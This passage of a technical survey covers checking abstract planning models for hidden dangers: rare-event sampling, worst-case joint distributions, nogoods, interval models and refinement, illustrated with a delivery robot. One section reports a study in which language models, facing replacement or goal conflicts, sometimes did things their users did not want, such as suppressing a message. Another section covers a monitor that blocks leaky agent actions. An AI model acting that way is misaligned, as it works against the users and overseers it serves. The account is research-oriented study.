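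Tests that cover every pair of values can miss combinations of three values. The five tests never combine a low battery with a dry floor and an empty corridor, although about 19% of ordinary runs do. Eight tests would cover every combination of three values for these four variables. The analyst must also be able to set the variables, and the tests don't measure how often a dangerous combination occurs.

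Rare-event sampling can estimate that frequency. In importance sampling, a simulator produces the rare conditions more often, and the analyst corrects for this afterwards by weighting the results. If the simulated floor is wet in half of the runs and a person is present in half, each run with both gets the weight

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.0008.$$

The weighted average is still 0.0001, but the estimate is much more precise. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the collision probability, the analyst needs about 700 runs, compared with a million ordinary ones. But the analyst has to know which conditions to make more common. Simulating low batteries more often, for example, would not reduce the number of runs needed.

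When harm develops in stages, a technique called splitting avoids some of this guesswork by copying runs that have moved closer to the harm. For example, an accident might have four stages, each following the previous one with probability 0.1. The expected number of accidents in 4,000 ordinary runs is 0.4. If the simulator instead starts 1,000 runs from each stage and multiplies the four observed frequencies, the standard error is about 19% of the accident probability. Splitting does not help the delivery robot, whose hazards are already present at the start.

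### When the conditions depend on each other

The joint probability of 0.0002 assumes that wet floors and people occur independently. In a real building, the person may be a cleaner who has just mopped the floor. If the analyst knows only the separate probabilities $p$ and $q$, the joint probability can lie anywhere within the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\, p + q - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

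For the robot, the upper bound is 0.01, which is reached if someone is present whenever the floor is wet. This is 50 times the assumed value and would raise the number of collisions from 100 to 5,000 per million runs. Even a weak correlation, with a coefficient of 0.1, would give a joint probability of about 0.0016, eight times the assumed value.

Dependence can also change the ranking for delivery. At the upper bound, the average delivery probability is 0.44 on a wet floor and 0.88 on a dry one. The floor's difference of conditional means is then −0.44, larger in magnitude than the battery's −0.35. The battery still explains about 91% of the variance, because low batteries are much more common than wet floors.

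An analyst can check for dependence without running the robot. An analyst who looked into the corridor at 1,000 random times would expect to see a wet floor and a person together ten times if their joint probability were at its upper bound, but only 0.2 times if the two were independent.

#### The worst joint distribution

When nobody has such observations, the analyst can calculate the highest risk that is consistent with what is known. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, do this for a monitor that blocks an AI agent's actions if they are too likely to break a security rule. Applied to the delivery robot, their approach gives a small linear program. Let $\mu_{wp}$ be the unknown probability of each combination of floor and person. The program is

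$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\; 0.5\,\mu_{11} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_{10} + \mu_{11} = 0.01, \quad \mu_{01} + \mu_{11} = 0.02, \quad \sum_{w,p} \mu_{wp} = 1.$$

The solution has $\mu_{11} = 0.01$ and a collision probability of 0.005.

In the paper's own example, an agent removes confidential material from one file, joins the result to a second file and sends it to an outsider. The first file is confidential with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is confidential with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

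$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 - (0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.272.$$

Risk is highest when conditions that are dangerous together coincide as often as possible, and separate causes of harm coincide as rarely as possible. In the worst case here, the removal fails only when the first file is confidential, so the first file leaks with probability $\min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1$. These leaks also never coincide with those from the second file, so the total risk is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of at least 30% would block this one only if it allowed for dependence between the variables.

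With $n$ yes/no variables, the exact program has $2^n$ unknowns. The researchers replaced it with a smaller one that tracks only the probabilities of single variables and pairs, and proved that its answer is never below the true maximum. They tested it on sequences of computer commands, with a rule that blocked any sequence whose risk exceeded 20%. Their method blocked every sequence it should have, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of them.

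This comparison overstates the harm done by assuming independence. The simulation drew each uncertain probability at random from its interval, and when it used the upper ends instead, it blocked 95.8% of the risky sequences. The test also counted a sequence as risky if its worst-case risk was above the limit, so it does not show how many actual leaks either method would prevent.

Worst-case estimates can also become too cautious to be useful. If a robot faces 100 independent hazards that each occur in 1% of runs, at least one occurs in 63% of runs. If the hazards may be dependent, the upper bound is 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach one over a long sequence of actions, even when every initial probability is small. More information can make the estimate less cautious. If corridor records showed that the robot's two hazards coincide in at most 0.1%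 of runs, adding this limit to the program would reduce the worst-case collision probability from 0.005 to 0.0005.

A robot that observes both hazards and waits when they coincide avoids collisions whatever the hazards' joint distribution. Keeping both variables in the model therefore protects the robot even if the model wrongly assumes they are independent, provided the robot's objective also penalises collisions.

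### Finding combinations without probabilities

A method that considers which outcomes are possible, but not how probable they are, will not miss a danger just because it is rare. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *Discovering hidden structure in factored MDPs*, use this idea to find "nogoods", which are combinations of variable values from which the goal is unreachable. For example, a Mars rover that has flipped upside down cannot complete its task, whatever its location or wheel direction, so one short combination can rule out millions of states.

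The researchers first replace each random action with a deterministic action for each possible outcome, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one. If a planner cannot reach the goal even when it can choose the outcomes, every policy has zero probability of success, as Kolobov, Mausam and Weld explain in *ReTrASE*, a paper about a planner that uses the same conversion.

The running example is a gremlin that wants to break an aeroplane and survive. It can hit the plane with a hammer, which always breaks the plane but kills the gremlin with probability 0.9. If we work backwards from the goal through the outcome where the gremlin survives, we find that it must be alive and have a hammer before it strikes. Before it picks up the hammer, it only needs to be alive. Success is possible from both combinations, so a nogood has to contradict both, as "the gremlin is dead" does.

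The full method, called SixthSense, has four steps:

1. Collect combinations from which the goal is reachable by working backwards through successful plans. The researchers start with 100.
2. Build a candidate nogood that contradicts all of them, favouring values that are common in the dead ends the planner has already met.
3. Check that the goal really is unreachable from every state that matches the candidate.
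4. Remove values from the candidate one at a time, as long as it still passes the check.

An exact check in step 3 is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Kolobov and colleagues therefore use a faster check that sometimes rejects a real nogood but never accepts a false one. By recognising dead ends early, SixthSense reduced planners' memory use by up to 90%.

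A nogood rules out success, but it may be harmless, like a robot with a dead battery in a cupboard. A wet floor and a person together are dangerous but not a nogood for the delivery robot, because it still delivers in 47.5% of such runs on a high battery. To find dangers, an analyst would have to replace the goal with a collision. Working backwards from a collision through "go" leads directly to the combination of a wet floor and a person, however rare it is. The nogoods would then include "dry floor" and "empty corridor", each of which rules out a collision. Because the check never accepts a false nogood, it would never classify a dangerous combination as harmless unless the model left out the possibility of a collision.

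#### Checking a policy for faults

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, apply the same principle directly to safety. They give every harmful state a value of 1 and calculate the value of any other state as

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\; \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V(s'),$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the set of states that could follow action $a$. The maximum assumes the worst possible outcome, and the minimum chooses the action that copes with it best. A state is safe if its value is 0, which means that some policy can avoid harm for certain.

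When the delivery robot faces a wet floor and a person, "go" has a value of 1 because a collision is possible. The state is still safe because "wait" has a value of 0. Going is therefore a fault, which Schmalz and Jain define as an action that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. A policy that always goes has this fault whether the combination occurs in one run in 5,000 or one in five billion.

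Working backwards from the harmful states is one way to find all the unsafe ones. This takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, but it ran out of memory on the test problems, which had too many harmful states to list. The paper's preferred algorithm, iPI, starts with a policy and looks for unsafe states along the policy's possible paths. It marks a state as unsafe if every action there could lead to a state it has already marked, and then tries other actions. It stops when it finds a safe policy or proves that the starting state is unsafe. Each unsuccessful attempt marks at least one more state, so there can be no more attempts than states.

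iPI took less than a second on almost all the test problems, which had up to 80 integer variables. Schmalz and Jain attribute this partly to the problems, which often let a policy avoid harm by repeating a short cycle of states. A problem without such easy solutions could take longer.

Ignoring probabilities also prevents the analyst from comparing risks. As with the ban on changing unknown features, a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision from waiting would count as much as a likely collision from going. An analyst could use this method to list possible dangers, then estimate their probabilities to decide which to deal with first.

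### A crossed experiment with language models

Researchers can also look for interactions without a transition model by running a crossed experiment, which varies several factors independently. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) uses a small experiment of this kind to test whether language models disclose personal data. The recipient is either a human or an AI agent, and the message is either plain text or structured data. Comparing all four combinations shows whether the two factors together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects.

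Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran a much larger experiment, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They placed 23 language models in 11 simulated work settings and measured how often the models did something their users would not want, such as suppressing a message. They varied 12 factors, including whether the model faced replacement, whether its goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for, and whether its instructions encouraged independence. The researchers set the factors for each run and estimated only the probability of the unwanted behaviour. They did not use a factored MDP or estimate how the environment changes from step to step.

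The unwanted behaviour occurred in 21% of 628,653 runs. The researchers had adjusted the settings to provoke it, so this rate is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The factors with the largest effects were instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts over goals, warnings against misbehaviour and instructions about independence.

As in importance sampling, the experiment deliberately made some conditions common, with a goal conflict in 75% of the runs where the setting allowed one. Even the rarest pairs of values should have occurred about 1,570 times in total, but that is only about six times for each of the 253 combinations of model and setting.

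The main analysis does not measure interactions between factors. It assumes that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{unwanted})}{1 - P(\text{unwanted})} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $F_i$ is the value of factor $i$, and $b$ and the $c_i$ are estimated from the data. The formula has no terms for pairs of factors, so each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are. Two factors can still be much more dangerous together than separately. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.01% and each factor multiplies its odds by 100, either factor alone raises the probability to about 1%, but both together raise it to 50%. What the formula cannot represent is a factor whose effect reverses when another factor changes, like the tyres that suit only one kind of floor.

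Adding irrelevant material to the setting made unwanted behaviour more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, but made almost no difference in Google's. An average over all the models would partly hide these effects. A factor's influence also varied with the setting. In one setting, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models failed to send it in 14% to 59% of runs with a goal conflict, but almost never without one. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the reason is harmless, because the models often asked the user for clarification first.

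They also estimated how much the formula fails to explain. For a few combinations of model and setting, they ran identical configurations 30 times to see how predictable the behaviour was. A version of the formula with extra details of each setting explained, on average, roughly half of what was predictable. Some of the rest could come from interactions between factors or from details that the formula omits, such as which transcript a model was reviewing. The researchers have published their data, so others could add terms for pairs of factors and measure how much more the formula explains.

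## Checking and refining an abstract model for hidden danger

The smaller model may merge a dangerous state with harmless ones, whichever ranking the modeller uses to choose variables. Averaging the probabilities of the original states can hide the danger completely, but keeping their range can show the modeller which merged state to split again.

### Averages, intervals and games

Suppose a modeller keeps the delivery robot's battery level and merges all four combinations of floor and person. If the robot goes, the collision probability is 0.5 in one combination and zero in the other three, so the modeller must choose a collision probability for the merged state.

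For a group of states $g$, an action $a$ and a next group $g'$, every original state $s$ in $g$ has its own probability of moving to $g'$:

$$p_s = \sum_{s' \in g'} P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways to combine these numbers:

- An averaged model uses $\sum_{s \in g} w_s\, p_s$, with weights $w_s$ that add up to one.
- An interval MDP records the range from $\min_s p_s$ to $\max_s p_s$.
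- A game adds an opponent, who picks one of the original states whenever a run enters the group. The agent then picks an action, and the next state follows the probabilities of the state the opponent picked.

The result of averaging depends on the weights. In *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions*, Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues weight each original state by the probability of being in it. For the delivery robot, this gives a collision probability of 0.0001, which is the correct long-run average, but a planner that uses it always chooses to go.

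Schmidt and colleagues give every state in a group the same weight, which raises the collision probability to $0.5/4 = 0.125$. On a high battery, going then appears to have a 0.831 probability of delivering, compared with 0.90 for waiting, so the planner always waits. The planner is this cautious only because the example is small. If the danger required four yes/no conditions instead of two, equal weights would give a collision probability of $0.5/16 \approx 0.031$, and the planner would always go.

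In the interval model, the collision probability ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, going when the battery is high delivers with probability 0.475, compared with 0.90 for waiting. A worst-case planner therefore always waits, which prevents every collision but loses about 50,000 deliveries per million runs.

The game has the same range but leads to a better policy, because the agent moves after the opponent. The agent can wait if the opponent picks the wet, occupied corridor and go otherwise. To use this policy, the robot must still observe the floor and the person.

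The interval model and the game can give very different worst cases. Suppose an agent that takes the corridor delivers with probability 0.9 from one room and 0.2 from another, and the probabilities are reversed for the lift. Once the rooms are merged, the interval model gives each action a worst-case delivery probability of 0.2. In the game, the agent takes the corridor from the first room and the lift from the second, so it delivers with probability 0.9 whatever the opponent does.

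The table shows what happens to the delivery robot if each planner maximises deliveries and assumes the worst wherever the model has a range.

| Model | Collision probability of going | Resulting policy | Deliveries per million | Collisions per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| averaged by visit frequency | 0.0001 | always go | 879,912 | 100 |
| averaged equally | 0.125 | always wait | 830,000 | 0 |
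| intervals | 0 to 0.5 | always wait | 830,000 | 0 |
| game | 0 or 0.5 | wait if wet and occupied | 879,990 | 0 |
| intervals, wet and dry floors separate | 0 if dry, 0 to 0.5 if wet | wait if wet | 879,500 | 0 |
| intervals, wet and occupied separate | 0.5 if wet and occupied, otherwise 0 | wait if wet and occupied | 879,990 | 0 |

The last two rows show the effect of splitting the merged state. Separating wet floors from dry ones recovers almost all the lost deliveries, and separating only the dangerous combination recovers the rest. The modeller can see from the range of 0 to 0.5 that the merged state needs splitting. The range would be just as wide if the combination occurred once in five billion runs.

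Observing the floor alone gained nothing in the searches that add one variable at a time, but it helps a worst-case planner, which starts by assuming that both hazards may be present.

These results depend on collisions preventing deliveries. The heavier robot delivers even after a collision, so a worst-case planner that counts only deliveries would always have it go. The modeller therefore has to examine the range for harm separately.

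### What the ranges guarantee

Let $V(s)$ be the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve from an original state $s$. Let $L(g)$ and $U(g)$ be the worst-case and best-case results for its group in the interval model or the game. Schmidt and colleagues prove that both models satisfy

$$L(g) \le V(s) \le U(g)$$

for every state $s$ in $g$, as long as no group mixes goal states with other states. For the delivery robot on a high battery, both models give a range from 0.90 to 0.95. The true value is 0.90 in the dangerous combination and 0.95 in the others.

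An averaged model has no such guarantee, and its result can be too low or too high. In the paper's counterexample, the best policy takes action $a$ and then action $b$, and reaches the goal with probability 0.6. Merging the first two states lowers the computed probability to 0.5, and merging a third state with them raises it to 1.

For example, these results occur if action $b$ succeeds with probability 0.4 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and otherwise leads to a permanent failure, while action $a$ moves from the first state to the second. With the two states merged, $b$ succeeds with probability $(0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5$. If the failure state is merged with them too, a failed attempt leads back to the same merged state, so the agent can try again until it succeeds.

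A similar mistake could hide an accident. If a modeller merged collisions and breakdowns with the delivery robot's starting states, the robot in the averaged model could hit someone and then try again, so the model would predict that it is certain to make its delivery eventually. The rule against mixing goal states with other states would allow this grouping, because neither a collision nor a breakdown is a goal state.

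Another common method uses one original state to represent its whole group. For the delivery robot, a dry, empty corridor gives a collision probability of zero and a wet, occupied one gives 0.5, so using either to represent both is wrong by 0.5 for the other. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes*, instead construct an artificial representative from the interval. Its one-step error is never larger than that of the best real representative. In the robot example, an artificial collision probability of 0.25 would be wrong by at most 0.25.

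Small errors can accumulate over a run. Zacchia Lun and colleagues cite a result by Bian and Abate that, in models without decisions, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each step leads to an error of at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$ in the probability of any event over $k$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, this limit is about 0.63.

### Grouping states by causes

Schmidt and colleagues also propose a way to choose the groups, called property-driven causal abstraction. It merges states that achieve a good or bad result for the same reasons:

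1. Solve the full model to find the best achievable probability $V(s)$ for every state. The property of interest can be reaching a goal or avoiding an unsafe state.
2. Choose an effect set, which contains the states whose values lie in a certain range. If the starting state has a value of 0.5, for example, a "good" effect set could contain every state with a value above 0.45.
3. Translate the variables into yes/no conditions, such as "the battery level is at least 3" or "the signal is red".
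4. Find the causes of the effect. A cause is a set of conditions that guarantees membership of the effect set and would no longer do so if any condition were removed. At least one possible state has to meet the conditions.
5. Put states in the same group if they meet exactly the same causes.

The running example is an electric taxi that has to carry a passenger across a grid without running out of battery. Being at the charging station with at least one unit of charge is a cause of a good result. None of the causes include whether the passenger is in the taxi, so the method ignores it. The number of states grows from 93 on a 3 × 3 grid to about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid.

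Suppose the delivery robot's only action is to go. If the effect set contains the starting states with a collision probability of at least 0.4, the only cause is "the floor is wet and a person is present". A wet floor is not enough by itself, because the corridor may be empty, and the cause doesn't need to include the battery level. The method finds this cause no matter how rarely the two conditions occur together.

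If the effect set instead contains the starting states with no risk of collision, the causes are "the floor is dry" and "the corridor is empty". A state can satisfy both, either one, or neither, so the method distinguishes all four combinations of floor condition and whether a person is present.

Once the robot can also wait, the method may miss the hazard. The values are now calculated under the best policy, and waiting avoids collisions from every starting state. If the property is avoiding collisions, all the starting states have the same value, which gives no basis for separating them.

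Using deliveries as the property does not solve this. With a high battery, the best delivery probability is 0.90 for the dangerous combination and 0.95 otherwise. With a low battery, these fall to 0.55 and 0.60. At the 10% margin mainly used in the experiments, the cut-off for a good state is about $0.9 \times 0.88 = 0.792$. A high battery is then the only cause of a good result, so the method merges all the floor and person values. An interval model built from these groups would always wait, but a model averaged by visit frequency would always go.

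#### Results on standard benchmarks

Schmidt and colleagues compared three ways to use the causes. The one-shot version follows the steps above. The iterative version starts the same way, then looks for states likely to reach the first effect set, finds the causes for those states, and continues this way for six rounds. The third version keeps in full every variable that appears in at least one cause and drops the rest.

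The main comparison leaves out the 38% of benchmarks that did not change when whole variables were dropped. On 13 of the remaining 14, the one-shot version kept less than 20% of the states. The iterative version usually kept more states but gave the best results. It produced narrow value ranges on 10 of the 14 benchmarks, but good policies on only five.

The game gave the best results overall. The interval models gave a range of zero to one for the goal probability on about half of the benchmarks, which is uninformative. Averaged models led to almost perfect policies in nearly half of the experiments and reasonable ones in about 35 of 44. In the other cases, the user could not tell from the averaged model that the policy was poor.

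"Good" effect sets produced better policies than "bad" ones but usually led to larger models. The researchers suggest this may be because people designed the benchmarks around success. This is a concern for safety analysis, which often starts from bad outcomes.

The method's main limitation is that it has to solve the full model first. Finding the causes can also be slow, and some calculations did not finish within 12 hours. The researchers therefore tested whether causes from a small model would work on larger versions of the same problem. The abstract models of these larger versions kept less than 20% of the states, and on several problems they still led to nearly optimal policies. But the policies were often worse than on the small models, and sometimes as bad as the worst possible policy.

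### Adding detail where the answer is unclear

Refinement can avoid solving the full model by starting with a small one and splitting merged states only when necessary. Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik (2024), in *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a widely used form called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. To check that a harm probability stays below a limit, a program can proceed as follows:

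1. Merge many states, and calculate the highest harm probability that the abstract model allows.
2. If this is within the limit, stop, because the original model cannot be worse.
3. Otherwise, find the abstract runs that exceed the limit, and check whether they can occur in the original model.
4. If they can, report the danger. If they cannot, split the merged states that made them appear possible, and return to step 2.

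For example, suppose the delivery robot waits on every wet floor. An abstract model that tracks the person and the robot's action, but not the floor, allows a collision whenever the robot goes while a person is present. In the original model, a collision also requires a wet floor, where the robot always waits. The program therefore separates wet floors from dry ones and finds that the robot cannot collide with a person.

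Most programs of this kind build the whole abstract model before they choose which states to split. Szekeres and colleagues split states while exploring, so parts of the model that the program never reaches can stay merged. Their example has two variables, $x$ and $y$, and a command that is available only when both equal 2. While $x$ is 0 or 1, the command is unavailable whatever $y$ is, so the program ignores $y$ until it reaches $x = 2$.

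A robot can also refine its model while it works. Nashed and colleagues' planner starts with a policy for a fully abstract model. Whenever the system enters a new merged state, the planner restores the details of that state and of any others that seem informative, and plans again. If this takes too long, the system uses its original abstract policy.

The paper applied this to a satellite that photographs points of interest on Earth under changing weather. The full model had 45,927 states, and the abstract model had 672. Solving a model with some of the details restored took less than 1% of the time needed to solve the full model.

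Restoring details on arrival would suit the delivery robot, which faces its hazards at the start of a run. But if a robot has to slow down before it reaches a slippery corner, the planner would have to restore the corner's details in advance.

#### Using sensitivity to choose what to refine

Sensitivity analysis can help decide which details to restore first. An early example is the planning program DRIPS, first presented in 1995 in *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin, 2013). DRIPS merges similar actions instead of similar states. An abstract medical test, for example, might cost between \$120 and \$300, depending on which specific test a doctor chooses.

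A plan that contains abstract actions has a range of expected utilities, which covers all the specific plans it could become. DRIPS discards a plan only if its upper limit is below another plan's lower limit. Otherwise, it takes the plan with the highest upper limit and replaces one of its abstract actions with more specific ones.

The sensitivity analysis chooses which action to replace. Let $U^+(p)$ be the upper limit for plan $p$, and let $U^+_a(p)$ be the lowest value to which replacing action $a$ could reduce it. If the replacement creates $n_a$ new plans, the action's priority is

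$$\frac{U^+(p) - U^+_a(p)}{n_a}.$$

DRIPS replaces the action with the highest priority. The cost of the medical test can vary by up to \$180 depending on which specific test is chosen, so it has a higher priority than a test with a narrower price range, other things being equal.

Haddawy and colleagues tried the program on the diagnosis and treatment of blood clots in the leg, a problem with 6,206 possible plans. It found the best plan after evaluating 655 abstract and specific plans. That run used priorities set by hand, so the smaller number of evaluations comes from the ranges and not from the sensitivity analysis.

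In a separate comparison, the researchers varied the model's penalty for a patient's death. Sensitivity analysis did much better than always replacing the first abstract action. It also did better than the hand-set priorities when the penalty was low. When the penalty was high, it evaluated slightly fewer plans than the hand-set priorities but took longer because it required more calculation.

This is a safer use of sensitivity than dropping the lowest-ranked variables. A poor choice slows DRIPS, but it still finds the best plan if it runs to the end. If a user stops it early, the best plan is still among the remaining candidates.

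### Full detail near known risks

Some smaller models keep every variable but ignore unlikely outcomes. If an ignored outcome occurs, the robot has no plan for the state it is in and has to stop and make one. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, point out that some places are too dangerous to stop in. In their example, a robot travelling along a pavement has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed. If the model ignores sliding, the robot may have to stop in traffic to plan its next move.

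The method restores all the outcomes near risky states and keeps only the most likely outcome elsewhere. A user first describes the features of states in which the robot should not stop to plan. The program then creates small sample problems from random walks through the full problem, solves them, and estimates how likely the robot is to reach a risky state. In the experiments, the program estimated this probability from thirty samples and used all the outcomes wherever it was at least 0.25.

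The researchers tested this on electric vehicle charging, a racetrack and sailing. They compared it with a model that keeps only the most likely outcome of every action and one that keeps two outcomes. For each problem, the table shows the average number of risky states that the agent entered without a plan, given as a range across the problem's versions.

| Problem | Most likely outcome | Two outcomes | Full detail near risks |
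|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle charging | 11.9–19.9 | 6.6–12.1 | 0 |
| Racetrack | 20.8–28.0 | 0–16.3 | 0–17.0 |
| Sailing | 9.6–52.9 | 11.6–33.2 | 0–13.3 |

Selective detail was usually best, but the model with two outcomes did better on two of the six racetracks, with averages of 11.6 and 17.0 on one of them. Selective detail also produced more efficient policies than the most likely outcome alone, with costs 0.3% to 17% above the minimum rather than 9% to 88%. It took 21% to 99.7% less time than solving the full problem.

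The threshold of 0.25 can still exclude serious risks. Suppose the delivery robot's collision probability on a wet, occupied floor were 0.2 instead of 0.5. This is below the threshold, so the model would keep only the most likely outcome of going, which is a delivery. The planner would then calculate no risk of collision.

Lowering the threshold would help only if the samples included the dangerous state. Thirty random starts would have only a 0.6% chance of including a state with both a wet floor and a person. A modeller who already knew about the combination could add it to the samples, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave identifying risks automatically to future work.

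### Testing the decisions that matter most

An analyst can also use the full model to check a policy that came from a smaller one. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) does this for policies learned by trial and error. The method looks up the policy's action in only some of the states and calculates what those actions imply for the rest.

For every state, the program calculates two probabilities of staying safe. The optimistic estimate assumes the safest possible action wherever the policy is still unknown, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the most dangerous one. Let $o(s,a)$ be the optimistic estimate after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The importance of the state is

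$$\max_a o(s,a) - \min_a o(s,a),$$

the most that a single decision there can change the chance of staying safe.

The program looks up the policy's actions in the most important states, sets those actions in the model and recalculates both estimates. A state is safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the required probability, and unsafe if its optimistic estimate does not. The program repeats this until the two estimates are close in every state or the analyst runs out of time.

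Suppose the delivery robot must be certain to avoid collisions. Twelve of its 16 starting states pass without a test, because neither action can cause a collision there. In the other four, the floor is wet and a person is present, and only the battery and parcel colour differ. Waiting is safe in these states, but going has a 0.5 chance of causing a collision. Their importance is therefore 0.5, and the program checks them first. Their importance doesn't depend on how rare they are.

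Pranger and colleagues first tested a policy in a small grid with lava and slippery tiles. The program classified all 196 states after looking up 33 actions, finding 145 safe and 51 unsafe. Choosing states at random required looking up almost every action. A second policy, trained from many starting positions, was safe in every state from which safety was possible.

The second test used drone policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, in a model with 25,517 states and five levels of wind disturbance. At the two highest levels, the method found 15 and 775 states from which the drone behaved unsafely even though a safe policy existed. At the lowest level, ranking the states by importance cut the running time from about 30 minutes to four and a half.

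For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the researchers grouped similar important states and tested 20% of each group by running the policy. They counted a whole group as unsafe if the policy failed in any test, and safe otherwise. This required up to five times fewer tests but gave up the guarantee. For example, if the policy fails in only one state in a group of 25, testing five at random misses it 80% of the time.

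### When the original model is wrong

All these checks compare a small model or a policy with a larger model, so the larger model's mistakes carry over to them. If the delivery robot's full model has no arrow from the person variable to the collision variable, it gives going on a wet floor the average collision probability of 0.01, whether or not a person is there.

Each method would miss the danger in its own way:

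- The interval model has a collision range of 0 to 0.01. On a high battery, going still appears to deliver with a probability of at least $0.95 \times 0.99 = 0.9405$, so the worst-case planner always goes and causes about 100 collisions per million runs.
- The game produces the same policy, because going appears to be better than waiting in every original state.
- Causal abstraction finds no causes for a collision probability of at least 0.4, because no starting state has one.
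- Counterexample-guided refinement, with a limit of 5% on harm, stops at step 2 and reports that the robot is safe.
- Selective detail keeps only the most likely outcome of going, because 0.01 is far below 0.25.
- Importance-driven testing stops before its first test if it uses the setting from the experiments, which ended the process once the estimates differed by less than 0.05 in every state. It leaves the wet-floor states unclassified when the robot must avoid collisions with certainty.

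DRIPS and the planner of Nashed and colleagues would also use the wrong probability. If the full model contained no collisions, every method would compute a harm probability of zero. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only for the given model.

Wider intervals can help when the arrows are right but the data are scarce. The range from merging states shows how much their probabilities differ in the model, but not how uncertain those probabilities are. A modeller can first give each original probability a confidence interval, as Schnitzer and colleagues do, and then take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound in each group. Combinations missing from the data would have wide intervals, so the merged range would stay wide.

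Finding a missing arrow requires evidence from outside the model. Run in a realistic simulator, the five tests that cover every pair of the delivery robot's variables would reveal the collisions, because they include the wet, occupied corridor regardless of what the model predicts. This works only if the person is on the list of variables, even without an arrow.

Comparing the model with an independent analysis can also reveal mistakes. Haddawy and colleagues found that the results of DRIPS differed from those of the published medical study that had supplied their data, and they traced the difference to an error in the study.
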